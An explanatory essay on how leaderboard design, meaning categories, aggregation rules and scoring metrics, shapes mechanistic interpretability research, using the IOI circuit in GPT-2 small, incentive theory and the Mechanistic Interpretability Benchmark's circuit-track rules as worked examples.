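# How leaderboard categories shape research methods in interpretability

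## Interpretability methods and the parts of a leaderboard

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside AI models. A language model learns the steps it uses to reach an answer during training, rather than being given them by programmers, so researchers have to infer them from the model's internal numbers. Mechanistic interpretability does this by breaking the computation into components and testing what each one contributes. The number of methods has grown quickly, and since 2024 researchers have begun to rank them on leaderboards, which are public tables that order submitted methods by their score on fixed tasks.

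A leaderboard has rules for what may enter, which entries compete with each other and how scores determine rank. Those rules might influence which methods researchers build. Whether the top-ranked method explains a model better than those below it is a separate question. Both questions depend on what the methods do, and one unfinished sentence can serve as an example to show most of what they do.

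### Mary, John and GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most readers would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object, and generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They measured success with logits, the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Across 100,000 examples, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

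GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each token in the sentence has its own vector, called the residual stream, which at first encodes the token and its position. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into logits. The intermediate values that the model computes for a given input are its activations. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. The task depends on them because "Mary" occurs near the start of the sentence and the model makes its prediction at the end, so attention heads have to carry the name across.

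Researchers use activation patching to find out which heads carry the information. They run the model on the Mary and John sentence, then on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, where no name repeats, so no answer stands out. Then they run the original again, but replace one head's output with its output from the other sentence. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, that head's original output was helping the model do the task. A cruder test sets the head's output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual average value, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results.

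Working back from the output in this way, they found a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out the task. It has 26 heads and works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it suppresses attention to John. A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

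A circuit identifies which parts of a model perform a task, but doesn't by itself show what their activations encode. The suppressing heads carry two signals in the same vectors, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. A featurizer is a function meant to separate such signals. It maps an activation vector into a space where each concept should be easier to isolate.

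Two featurizers are very common in the field, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and distributed alignment search (DAS). An SAE trains without labels, learning to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a very large set, and the researcher then searches for the features that match a concept such as "position of the repeated name". With DAS, the researcher first writes a small hypothetical algorithm that has that position as one of its variables. DAS then learns directions in activation space that behave like the variable, meaning that swapping the activations along those directions between two sentences should change the model's output just as swapping the variable changes the algorithm's. This gives DAS an advantage in any ranking that includes both methods, because it is trained to find the target variable and an SAE is not.

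Methods can also be single-layer, reading or changing activations at one layer, or multi-layer, handling several layers together. In the Mary and John circuit, the suppressing heads are in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. A single-layer method applied to the residual stream after layer 8 could pick up signals from the suppressing heads in both layers, since every earlier layer has added its output by then, but it could not identify which layer a signal came from or trace what happens to it next.

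### What a leaderboard consists of

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a benchmark for predictive models: a learning problem, a dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the plainest case the score is an average error,

score(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the submitted model, xᵢ one of n test inputs, yᵢ the correct answer for it, and ℓ a penalty for the gap between the two.

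Interpretability leaderboards have the same parts with some additions. The first part is the tasks, and ease of scoring strongly influences which ones people use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) still relies on IOI four years on and gives practical reasons for the choice: the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work is available for comparison. For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) picked two tasks because they were heavily studied and two because they were not, partly out of concern that researchers who always use the same tasks end up tuning their methods to them.

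Test data usually come in two sets, one public and one private. Entrants can try their methods on the public set as often as they like. The organisers withhold the private set and use it to calculate the official score. MIB's private IOI set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data, so a method that had merely fitted the familiar names should score lower on it.

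A track is a separate contest within a benchmark, with its own task, submission format and ranking. MIB has one track for circuits and another for variables such as the position of the repeated name. A category is broader, and can be any division that determines which entries the organisers rank against each other, such as that between single-layer and multi-layer methods. Submission rules are the conditions an entry must meet to be scored. The aggregation rule is the formula that turns an entry's scores, one for each combination of task and model, into a single rank.

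### The shared-task tradition

Such contests are much older than interpretability research. Researchers in language processing call them shared tasks, which *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) defines as community-organised challenges in which teams submit systems to solve specific tasks. The practice grew out of a crisis of confidence in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing the field of relying on glamour and deceit and of building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything. Funding collapsed. The linguist Mark Liberman describes the solution found by Fred Jelinek, who led IBM's speech research from 1972, and his group in the obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010). They compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, using a metric fixed in advance and calculated automatically.

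DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, turned this into a competition between laboratories. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the first contest, in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such statistical models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, to general surprise. The next year, with five more teams invited, it won decisively, which more or less ended a dispute that years of argument had failed to settle.

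Liberman credits the method with making the field easier to enter, since newcomers received a well-defined task and the data to work on it, and with giving researchers common goals. It also produced proof of gradual progress, which kept funding stable for decades before any product succeeded, and many small improvements accumulated in that time. In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho calls it the "crucial but unappreciated methodology" behind the success of predictive modelling. His version has three parts: public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores entries on hidden test data. Scoring alone may not be enough for fast progress. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the fastest progress to fields that combine challenges with shared data and shared code, and cites the Netflix Challenge as a contest whose entrants could not build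 on each other's programs.

Some evidence also suggests that the resulting rankings hold beyond the test set. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports that image-recognition models keep much the same order from one dataset to another, although their scores do not carry over. The order held even on a dataset that researchers had built to resemble ImageNet only in size. According to Hardt, this stability does not extend to benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking. Most interpretability leaderboards are of that type.

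The case for shared tasks rests largely on hindsight, as Hardt concedes. No comparable field went without them, so there is no control. DARPA's contests rewarded only predictive accuracy, which Koch and Peterson say displaced other values, including efficiency, parsimony and explainability. They connect this to the later dominance of ever-larger neural networks, but they also attribute much of that dominance to cheap computing power and large datasets, so the contests' effect is hard to isolate.

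### How design can act on research

A leaderboard can influence research through the entries it accepts. MIB's circuit track, for instance, accepts either an importance score for every component or connection, or a set of nine circuits of different sizes. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, probably the best-known result in the area, would not qualify as it stands because it is a single circuit. MIB's organisers use this format because they wanted to compare methods for finding circuits, not individual circuits. But the format also gives researchers who want to appear in the table a reason to automate their search for circuits.

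A leaderboard's design also determines which methods are compared with each other. If DARPA had put rule-based and statistical systems into separate categories in 1987, each category would have had a winner, but neither ranking would have shown the result that changed the field. Separate categories can also protect a young approach that would lose an open contest today but might win one in five years. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) raises a similar worry about the choice of tasks, which can favour some classes of model and unfairly hold back others.

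Finally, the aggregation rule combines scores into a rank, and the choice of rule can change the winner. Suppose method A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three tasks, and method B scores 0.7 on each. B wins if the organisers average the scores, 0.70 to 0.67, but A wins if they count tasks won, two to one. Averaging is the usual choice, and as *The Benchmark Lottery* points out, it can give a low rank to a method that does badly on any one of the bundled tasks. Researchers who know this have good reason to prefer methods that are passable on every task.

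### Why interpretability is a hard case

In the formula for the average error, yᵢ is the correct answer. For a benchmark of handwritten digits, anyone can supply it by looking at the picture. For the Mary and John sentence, everyone knows the right next word, but interpretability researchers want to know which components produced it, and nobody knows that for an ordinary trained model. Mueller and colleagues write that if they knew the true circuit, they could count how much of it a method had found and how much of what it found was wrong. Because they don't, they score faithfulness, which is how closely a proposed explanation reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on its components.

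The original IOI study shows how poorly such a score can track what it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the full model's average logit difference, 3.56, and the circuit's when everything outside it is disabled. The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. They also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and some others, and its gap was 0.1. They considered the two circuits comparable on this measure, but a leaderboard sorted by it would put the naive circuit first.

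The naive circuit is nonetheless the worse explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then comparing their behavior. When they disabled heads at random or by group, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the naive one did much worse. Even the larger circuit failed a harder version of the test, in which they searched for the most damaging set of heads and found gaps of up to 3.09. Completeness is the most important property here, but a leaderboard can't feasibly check every possible set of heads, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

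Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a general way to put the problem. A score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions, and larger conclusions need more of them. If the test prompts are independent of the method, come from one distribution and are numerous enough, a high score justifies the expectation that the method will score well on similar prompts. To conclude that it has found the model's real mechanism, one must also assume that faithfulness tracks mechanism, and more test prompts do nothing to establish that. (Some researchers check the assumption on small models into which they have trained a known circuit.)

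Without an answer key, the organisers' choices partly determine what counts as a good result. Even the choice of replacement sentence in patching matters. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it over the random one. They acknowledge that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important to a ...".

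The most direct evidence that a field acts on the claim would be a change in what researchers submit after a rule appears. If organisers open a category for multi-layer methods and entries of that kind go from rare to common, the rule is a plausible cause, and a more convincing one if work outside the contest shows no such shift. Where there are too few entries to count, one can recompute the ranking from the same published scores with different categories or a different formula. If a different method then comes first, the rule helped to pick the winner. This would not show that anyone had changed their research because of the rule, though anyone who adopted the winning method because of its rank would also have been relying on the rule.

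## What theories of incentives and ranking predict

Long before interpretability had leaderboards, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a version of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and good writing. The paper gives conditions under which the critics are right.

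### Ten weeks of research

In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The agent cares about the total amount of work but not how it is split, and will do some work without reward, since most people enjoy some work. The employer can measure results in some tasks but not in others, and decides how much to pay for the measured ones.

Suppose a researcher has ten weeks, is happy to work all of them, and divides them between raising a method's leaderboard score and checking that the explanation it gives is true. The project's value is the number of weeks spent on one task multiplied by the number spent on the other, so a high score is worth nothing if nobody has checked the explanation. If rank brings no reward, the researcher has no reason to prefer either task and may as well choose the split that is best for the field, which is five weeks of each, for a value of 25. If a higher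 score brings even a small benefit, such as easier publication, the researcher spends all ten weeks on the score, because a week of checking takes the same effort and brings the researcher no such benefit. The project's value then falls to zero.

In this version, the size of the benefit doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar general result: when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage regardless of the measured results.

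The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. Some interpretability research may fit this case, since code that runs thousands of interventions to calculate a faithfulness score can also run many of the checks. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only in the first. For a leaderboard, that would mean one group competing on score while another, whose pay doesn't depend on rank, tests whether the winning explanations are true.

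Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the model to benchmarks. A designer chooses how much each test item counts, and a laboratory responds by investing where the return is highest. For a single item, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how cheaply effort improves it, s is the noise in its score and r is the laboratory's dislike of risk. If w and x are both 1 and rs is also 1, the item should get a weight of one half. If rs is 3, it should get a quarter. Most benchmarks give every item the same weight, which favours whatever is cheapest to improve. In a standard set of language-model tests, Haupt and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to raise the score on half of the items, and extra pretraining on only 14%.

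A new leaderboard category rewards work that previously went unrewarded, so incentive theory predicts that researchers will shift effort into it and away from work that fits no category. It also predicts that they will move first to categories where they can raise scores easily and reliably.

With many competitors, the result also depends on how much they differ. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who spread investment over several categories to win as many comparisons as possible. If all of them are equally good at turning investment into results, there is a stable outcome in which they all build the same thing. In one example with two developers and two categories, each developer is four times as productive as the other in a different category, and each can end up investing only in the category where it is stronger.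 Categories may therefore add little variety to a field where every group has the same tools and training.

### Who else is in the table

Under some aggregation rules, a method can lose its lead to a rival even though neither method's scores change. Suppose a leaderboard orders methods by their average rank across three tasks. Method A beats method B on tasks 1 and 2, and B beats A on task 3, so A leads. Then methods C and D enter. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks and fall between them on the third, where A drops from second to fourth. B now has the better average rank and takes the lead.

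| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, two entrants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B, two entrants | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A, four entrants | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B, four entrants | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, but it would have tied with A if there had been only one newcomer. The newcomers might be there by chance, but B's developers could produce the same effect by submitting two weaker variants that do well only on task 3.

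In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about elections to benchmarks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that builds an overall ranking from only the tasks' rankings can meet four conditions at once: no single task decides the outcome, a model that beats another on every task ranks above it, the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are entered, and the rule works for every possible set of rankings. Ordering models by their average rank across tasks fails the third condition.

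Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of models in each of eleven rank-based benchmarks and searched for the additional entrants that would most change the order of those models. In over half of the benchmarks, adding entrants moved some model by at least half the length of the table. This is a worst case, since they chose the entrants for their effect.

They ran a different test on seven benchmarks that average scores, replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This keeps the order of models within the task but shrinks the gaps between them. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more the overall ranking changed, with a correlation of 0.96. The replacements could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models in the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose task rankings differ a lot, compared with 11% in GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks. A benchmark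 can be stable because its tasks nearly duplicate each other, but researchers then learn little more from it than from a single task.

The test was severe, as the noise could wipe out nearly all of a task's correct answers. Shrinking the gaps between models' scores on a task has the same effect as lowering its weight in the average, so the finding is about weights. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a milder check on a suite of six benchmarks. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the leader changed in 38% of cases, and 23 models came first at least once. With weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of cases.

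Averaging scores would have protected A from C and D, since adding them doesn't change existing scores. But duplicate tasks can distort an average. In an example from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), three agents average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task makes the first and last agents swap places. An interpretability benchmark that runs one task on several similar models could have the same problem.

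The choice between such rules has visible effects in TabArena, a leaderboard for methods that make predictions from tables of data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran 16 models on 51 datasets and ranked them in several ways. Elo, a rating system from chess, uses only wins and losses between pairs, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten expected wins for each loss. The normalised score gives 1 to the best method on a dataset and 0 to the median method and everything below it. These are four of the entries, each tuned and combined across settings:

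| Method | Elo | Average rank | Normalised score | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1569 | 8.5 | 0.537 | 1 |
| TabM | 1552 | 9.2 | 0.502 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 9.9 | 0.452 | 2 |
| TabPFNv2 | 1414 | 14.9 | 0.476 | 11 |

TabPFNv2 ranks eleventh by both Elo and average rank, which put the entries in the same order, but third by normalised score and first by datasets won. It can only handle fairly small datasets, and on the others Erickson and colleagues gave it the result of an untuned random forest, an older and weaker method. Every method that beats the random forest on those datasets worsens TabPFNv2's Elo and average rank, but its normalised score cannot fall below zero, however many methods do better.

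Developers who know that the ranking formula can decide the winner have a reason to try to influence it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that can work to shift a benchmark's weights towards their own strengths, and finds that they gain more from doing so when the stakes are higher or the design is easier to influence. In a specialised field, the people who write the rules may also be competitors. Erickson and colleagues disclose that their team includes developers of RealMLP and TabPFNv2. Such overlap makes a published formula and downloadable results more useful, because outsiders can use them to recalculate the ranking, but it isn't evidence of bias.

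Average rank is the rule most exposed to irrelevant entrants, but it isn't a bad rule, and in one study it was the hardest to cheat by training on the benchmark's tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to improperly train on to move a model into first place. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, the median was 22 under mean win rate, which gives the same order as average rank when there are no ties, and 13 under a simple average of scores. A huge gain on one task can raise a model's average score a lot, but under average rank it can't count for more than first place on that task.

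Merging two categories, such as single-layer and multi-layer methods, into one table can change the relative order of methods from the same category if the organisers use average rank, but not if they average scores over the same tasks.

### Repeated entries and many columns

Even a good formula depends on accurate scores, and repeated submission can make them less accurate. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, teams see a public score after each entry. A team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its entries to random quirks of the test data.

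Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose releasing less information. Their mechanism compares each entry's error with the team's previous best. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old figure, so teams learn nothing from small fluctuations. With a margin of 0.01 and a previous best of 0.30, an entry with an error of 0.295 leaves the displayed figure at 0.30, and one with 0.284 changes it to 0.28.

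In the worst case, the error in Kaggle's public scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies Kaggle's error by ten and the Ladder's by about 1.26. Real contestants may cause much less error. When Blum and Hardt replayed the entries from a Kaggle contest with little overfitting, the two systems' leaderboards did not differ significantly. The Ladder's drawback is that it hides real improvements smaller than its margin, and Liberman's case for shared tasks rests partly on the accumulation of small improvements.

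A team with several accounts can get around the limit. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Categories that share test data could have a similar effect, since a team that enters all of them receives several sets of feedback.

A larger number of columns also makes it easier to come first by luck. Take ten equally good methods and one column of scores, so that chance alone decides the winner. Each method has a 10% chance of coming first. With eleven independent columns, the chance that a given method tops at least one is

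1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

or 69%. On average, about seven of the ten could truthfully report a first place. If the organisers then split the ten methods into two categories of five, each with its own eleven columns, the chance for each method rises to 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. The same arithmetic favours a developer who tests many variants in private and publishes only the best.

Real columns are not independent. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims to the best result in a field, notes that tasks in one benchmark often share data sources and evaluation procedures. If all eleven columns always agreed, the chance of placing first in at least one would be 10%, so for partly correlated columns it will usually be between 10% and the 69% for independent columns. A first place in one column is still weak evidence unless the margin is large or the result holds on new data.

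### The case for separate categories

A single table can also mislead, as when it ranks DAS against sparse autoencoders even though DAS has the advantage of supervised training. A researcher without the training examples that DAS requires needs to know which unsupervised method is best, and a combined table can list that method halfway down.

Erickson and colleagues also ranked methods separately on the 33 datasets that TabPFNv2 can handle, and TabPFNv2 led that category by a large margin. Someone with a small dataset who looked only at the full table would have picked the wrong method.

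Categories can also draw attention to methods that train quickly. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, had the highest Elo of any entry run with default settings and came tenth overall. RealMLP came first after tuning, but took about 960 times as long to train. A separate table for untuned methods would show CatBoost in first place.

Lower-ranked methods may also contribute something the leader lacks. A combination of all the models in TabArena beat every individual model, and the models that contributed most were not always the highest ranked. Erickson and colleagues recommend publishing any new model that beats the others on at least one dataset. That would help new approaches get published, but if chance alone decided the winners on 51 independent datasets, a method no better than its nine rivals would almost certainly win at least one.

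Organisers can limit this problem by defining categories before they see the results and by keeping a combined table alongside the separate ones. A category that reflects a real difference in the resources or information a method needs also gives readers a reason to care who won it.

### A small field that cares about truth

The ten-week example assumed that the researcher got nothing from checking an explanation. Most researchers presumably want their explanations to be true, and Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves note that work people do without incentives can matter a great deal when there are several tasks. Suppose c weeks of checking are worth 6√c to the researcher in personal satisfaction, and each week spent on the score brings a benefit of b. The researcher then chooses c to maximise

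b(10 − c) + 6√c

which gives c = 9/b² as long as that is no more than ten weeks. If b is 1, the researcher spends nine weeks on checking. If b is 1.5, it is four weeks, and if b is 3, only one. The direction of the effect is always the same, but theory can't supply b, so it can't say whether a leaderboard costs the field a few days of checking or most of it.

Interpretability is a small field, which adds to the uncertainty. Fewer submissions mean less overfitting to the test data, but one irrelevant entrant affects average ranks more in a table of ten methods than in a table of a thousand. Researchers who know each other's work may pay less attention to rank, or they may care more about it because everyone will notice.

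Even data from much larger leaderboards have not settled how strong the incentives are. Raman and colleagues followed 422 language models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Some developers kept distinct strengths throughout. This fits a model in which developers respond to category scores, but they might also have fixed their weakest areas because customers complained. Raman and colleagues say their results do not establish that evaluation caused the pattern, since competition and model development change together.

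## The written rules of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Incentives of this kind only affect work that a leaderboard ranks, and its written rules determine which work that is. Mueller and colleagues set out the rules for MIB in a paper and on a website. In 2025 BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a contest on the benchmark. Its call for submissions, *Shared Task* (2025), added details about how to enter. These documents show what the organisers allow and what would score well, but not whether any researchers changed their research because of them.

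### Eleven columns

Both tracks share four tasks. The first two are IOI, the Mary and John task, and adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. MCQA consists of multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has school science questions in an easy set and a challenge set. The variable track adds a fifth task, RAVEL, about the country, continent and language of cities.

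Entrants work with four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. The organisers keep a pairing of model and task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. That leaves eleven columns in the circuit track, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

| Task | Models | Private test examples |
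|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 1,000 each for addition and subtraction |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 50 |
| ARC (easy) | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 1,188 |
| ARC (challenge) | Llama-3.1 | 586 |

IOI has four columns and arithmetic has one, so improving on all four IOI columns raises a method's unweighted average four times as much as an equal improvement on arithmetic. Llama-3.1 accounts for five columns. A group whose hardware can run only the two smaller models can fill only three columns.

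The 75% rule keeps researchers from looking for the mechanism of a skill the model lacks. It also means that models mostly succeed on the benchmark's tasks, so a method that is unusually good at explaining errors is unlikely to score higher for it.

### How the circuit track scores a circuit

The basic measure is faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full model and C is the circuit. Each test prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer, and m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one. To compute m(C), the evaluation code runs the model on the original prompt but replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual prompt. To compute m(∅), it replaces all the activations in the model.

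Suppose the right name leads by 4 in the full model and trails by 4 when everything is replaced. A circuit that leaves it 2 ahead has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. One that leaves it 6 ahead has a faithfulness of 1.25. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components reduce the right name's lead, and a circuit that leaves them out can give that name a larger lead than the full model does.

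For each column, the organisers score nine circuits from each method. These may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. If k is the share of edges and f(k) the faithfulness at that size, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1 on CPR and 0 on CMD.

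Mueller and colleagues created two scores because researchers use "circuit" in two senses. Some mean the part of a model that performs a task well, and others mean the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures. CPR suits the first sense and CMD the second, so methods that remove components working against the right answer do better on CPR, while methods that keep them do better on CMD.

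The evaluation code approximates the areas from nine points. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which adds the full model as a tenth point and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Each circuit's weight depends on how far its point is from its neighbours, and most of the points are at the small end, so the weights differ enormously. The table lists the weights alongside two invented methods. The early method finds a compact circuit that matches the model, while the late one finds nothing until it has a tenth of the edges and then overshoots.

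| Edges kept | Weight | Early method's f | Late method's f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | 0.0065 in total | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2%, 5% | 0.06 in total | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| **CMD** | | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The late method wins on CPR by a wide margin. The six circuits of 5% or less together weigh 0.074, less than a fifth as much as the 50% circuit. A researcher aiming for a high CPR therefore has little reason to work on small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand.

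Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for having no upper limit and for emphasising large circuits. They point out that even a random ordering of components scores about 0.25, because the last stretch of the curve has to rise to 1 when the circuit includes everything. CMD fixes the lack of an upper limit but still emphasises large circuits. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare two real faithfulness curves for Qwen3-1.7B on matching verbs to their subjects, and both CPR and CMD give the better score to the curve that rises late and overshoots. Both groups propose scores that use a logarithmic scale of circuit size, so that the step from 1% to 2% counts as much as the step from 10% to 20%.

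Overshooting can raise a CPR score substantially. The highest CPR that Arad and colleagues list is 3.20, which the baseline EAP-IG scored for IOI on Gemma-2. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. A circuit as good as the model would score about 1, so most of the 3.20 comes from favoring the right name more strongly than Gemma-2 does.

The same baseline has a CMD of 0.04 in the same column, which is nearly perfect. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because if faithfulness averages 3.20 across circuit sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 2.20. The circuits probably differ because one can rank edges by their signed effect, which puts the helpful ones first, or by the size of the effect in either direction, which keeps harmful ones too. A method can therefore do well in both tables without producing any one explanation that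 scores well on both metrics.

Both scores also measure only what a circuit can do by itself, and a method gets no credit for finding the parts that the model depends on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures of this dependence. The first, kill, is the share of the model's performance lost when the circuit's activations are replaced. The second, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so a circuit made of general-purpose components scores poorly on it, though under MIB's rules it can score as well as a specialised one.

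### What a node costs

Some methods choose individual edges, and others choose whole components, called nodes. MIB measures the size of either selection in edges, counting each included node as all of its outgoing edges.

A toy model with an input, three components (A, B and C) and an output has ten edges if each part feeds every later part. If the mechanism runs from the input through A and C to the output, an edge-level method can submit exactly that path, which is three edges, or 30% of the total. A node-level method has to include all the outgoing edges of the input, A and C, which number four, three and one respectively. That makes eight edges, or 80%, which is over the limit for even the largest of the nine circuits.

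The general formula is

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

with the sum running over the circuit's edges. N_u is the set of dimensions in the output of the node u where the edge starts, and N_C is the set of dimensions included in the circuit. A method that kept only a tenth of A's dimensions would pay 0.3 edges instead of three. Finer selection is therefore cheaper. Position matters as well, since a node near the input feeds more of the model than one near the output. In the toy model the input costs four times as much as C.

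A good argument for this accounting is that a node-level circuit keeps all of a component's connections, so it is less specific than an edge-level circuit about which of them matter. But some of the advantage that the website reports for edge-level circuits over node-level ones comes from the size formula.

Arad and colleagues' results suggest that the handicap is serious but not always decisive. In the four IOI columns and the arithmetic column, plain attribution patching on nodes has a CPR between 0.26 and 0.30, barely better than random ordering, while the edge-level version ranges from 0.26 to 1.29. On MCQA, though, a node-level method with integrated gradients has the highest CPR they list for Llama-3.1, at 1.87, and narrowly the highest for Gemma-2, at 1.71.

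### What goes in the file

MIB accepts two file formats, which suit different methods. Entrants can upload importance scores, from which the organisers build a circuit at each of nine sizes by taking the highest-scoring parts, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Entrants can instead upload nine separate circuits, which need not overlap.

Importance scores suit attribution methods, which already produce a ranking. Mask learning is better suited to separate circuits, because it trains a set of switches to turn off as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance. A conventional mask has one size, so covering the whole range of sizes requires training many masks. Arora and colleagues estimate that doing this for their two mask-learning baselines takes about 50 times as much compute as their own method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr).

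MAttr also learns a mask, but it produces a ranking. At each training step it picks a circuit size at random, with every size equally likely, keeps the parts with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Over many steps, this trains the scores to maximise the average logit difference across all circuit sizes, which is very nearly what CPR measures. Arora and colleagues give other reasons for the design, including that older mask-learning methods are computationally demanding and unstable. They also report strong results on their own measure, which gives small circuits more weight.

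A less visible rule is that the circuit track always takes replacement activations from counterfactual prompts. A method that estimates an edge's importance with average activations is therefore scored using a slightly different intervention from its own. On IOI with GPT-2, attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues report that counterfactual activations generally work best. This is probably partly because the benchmark also tests circuits with them, and testing with averages might produce a different result.

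The file format has entries only for nodes and edges, so it excludes circuits that contain sparse autoencoder features or components that matter at only one token. Arora and colleagues had to build an extension, MIB+, to score these circuits.

For the circuit track, an entrant uploads the circuits and names the method that produced them, but doesn't have to submit the code. The 2025 contest also invited a technical report of up to four pages. An entrant could therefore tune the circuits by hand for each column, or use a different method for each, and still meet the file requirements. The organisers also don't score how much compute a method uses, which favours slow and thorough methods, although an entrant may be unable to run a slow method on the larger models. Exact edge patching, which tests edges one by one, has scores in only three of the eleven columns.

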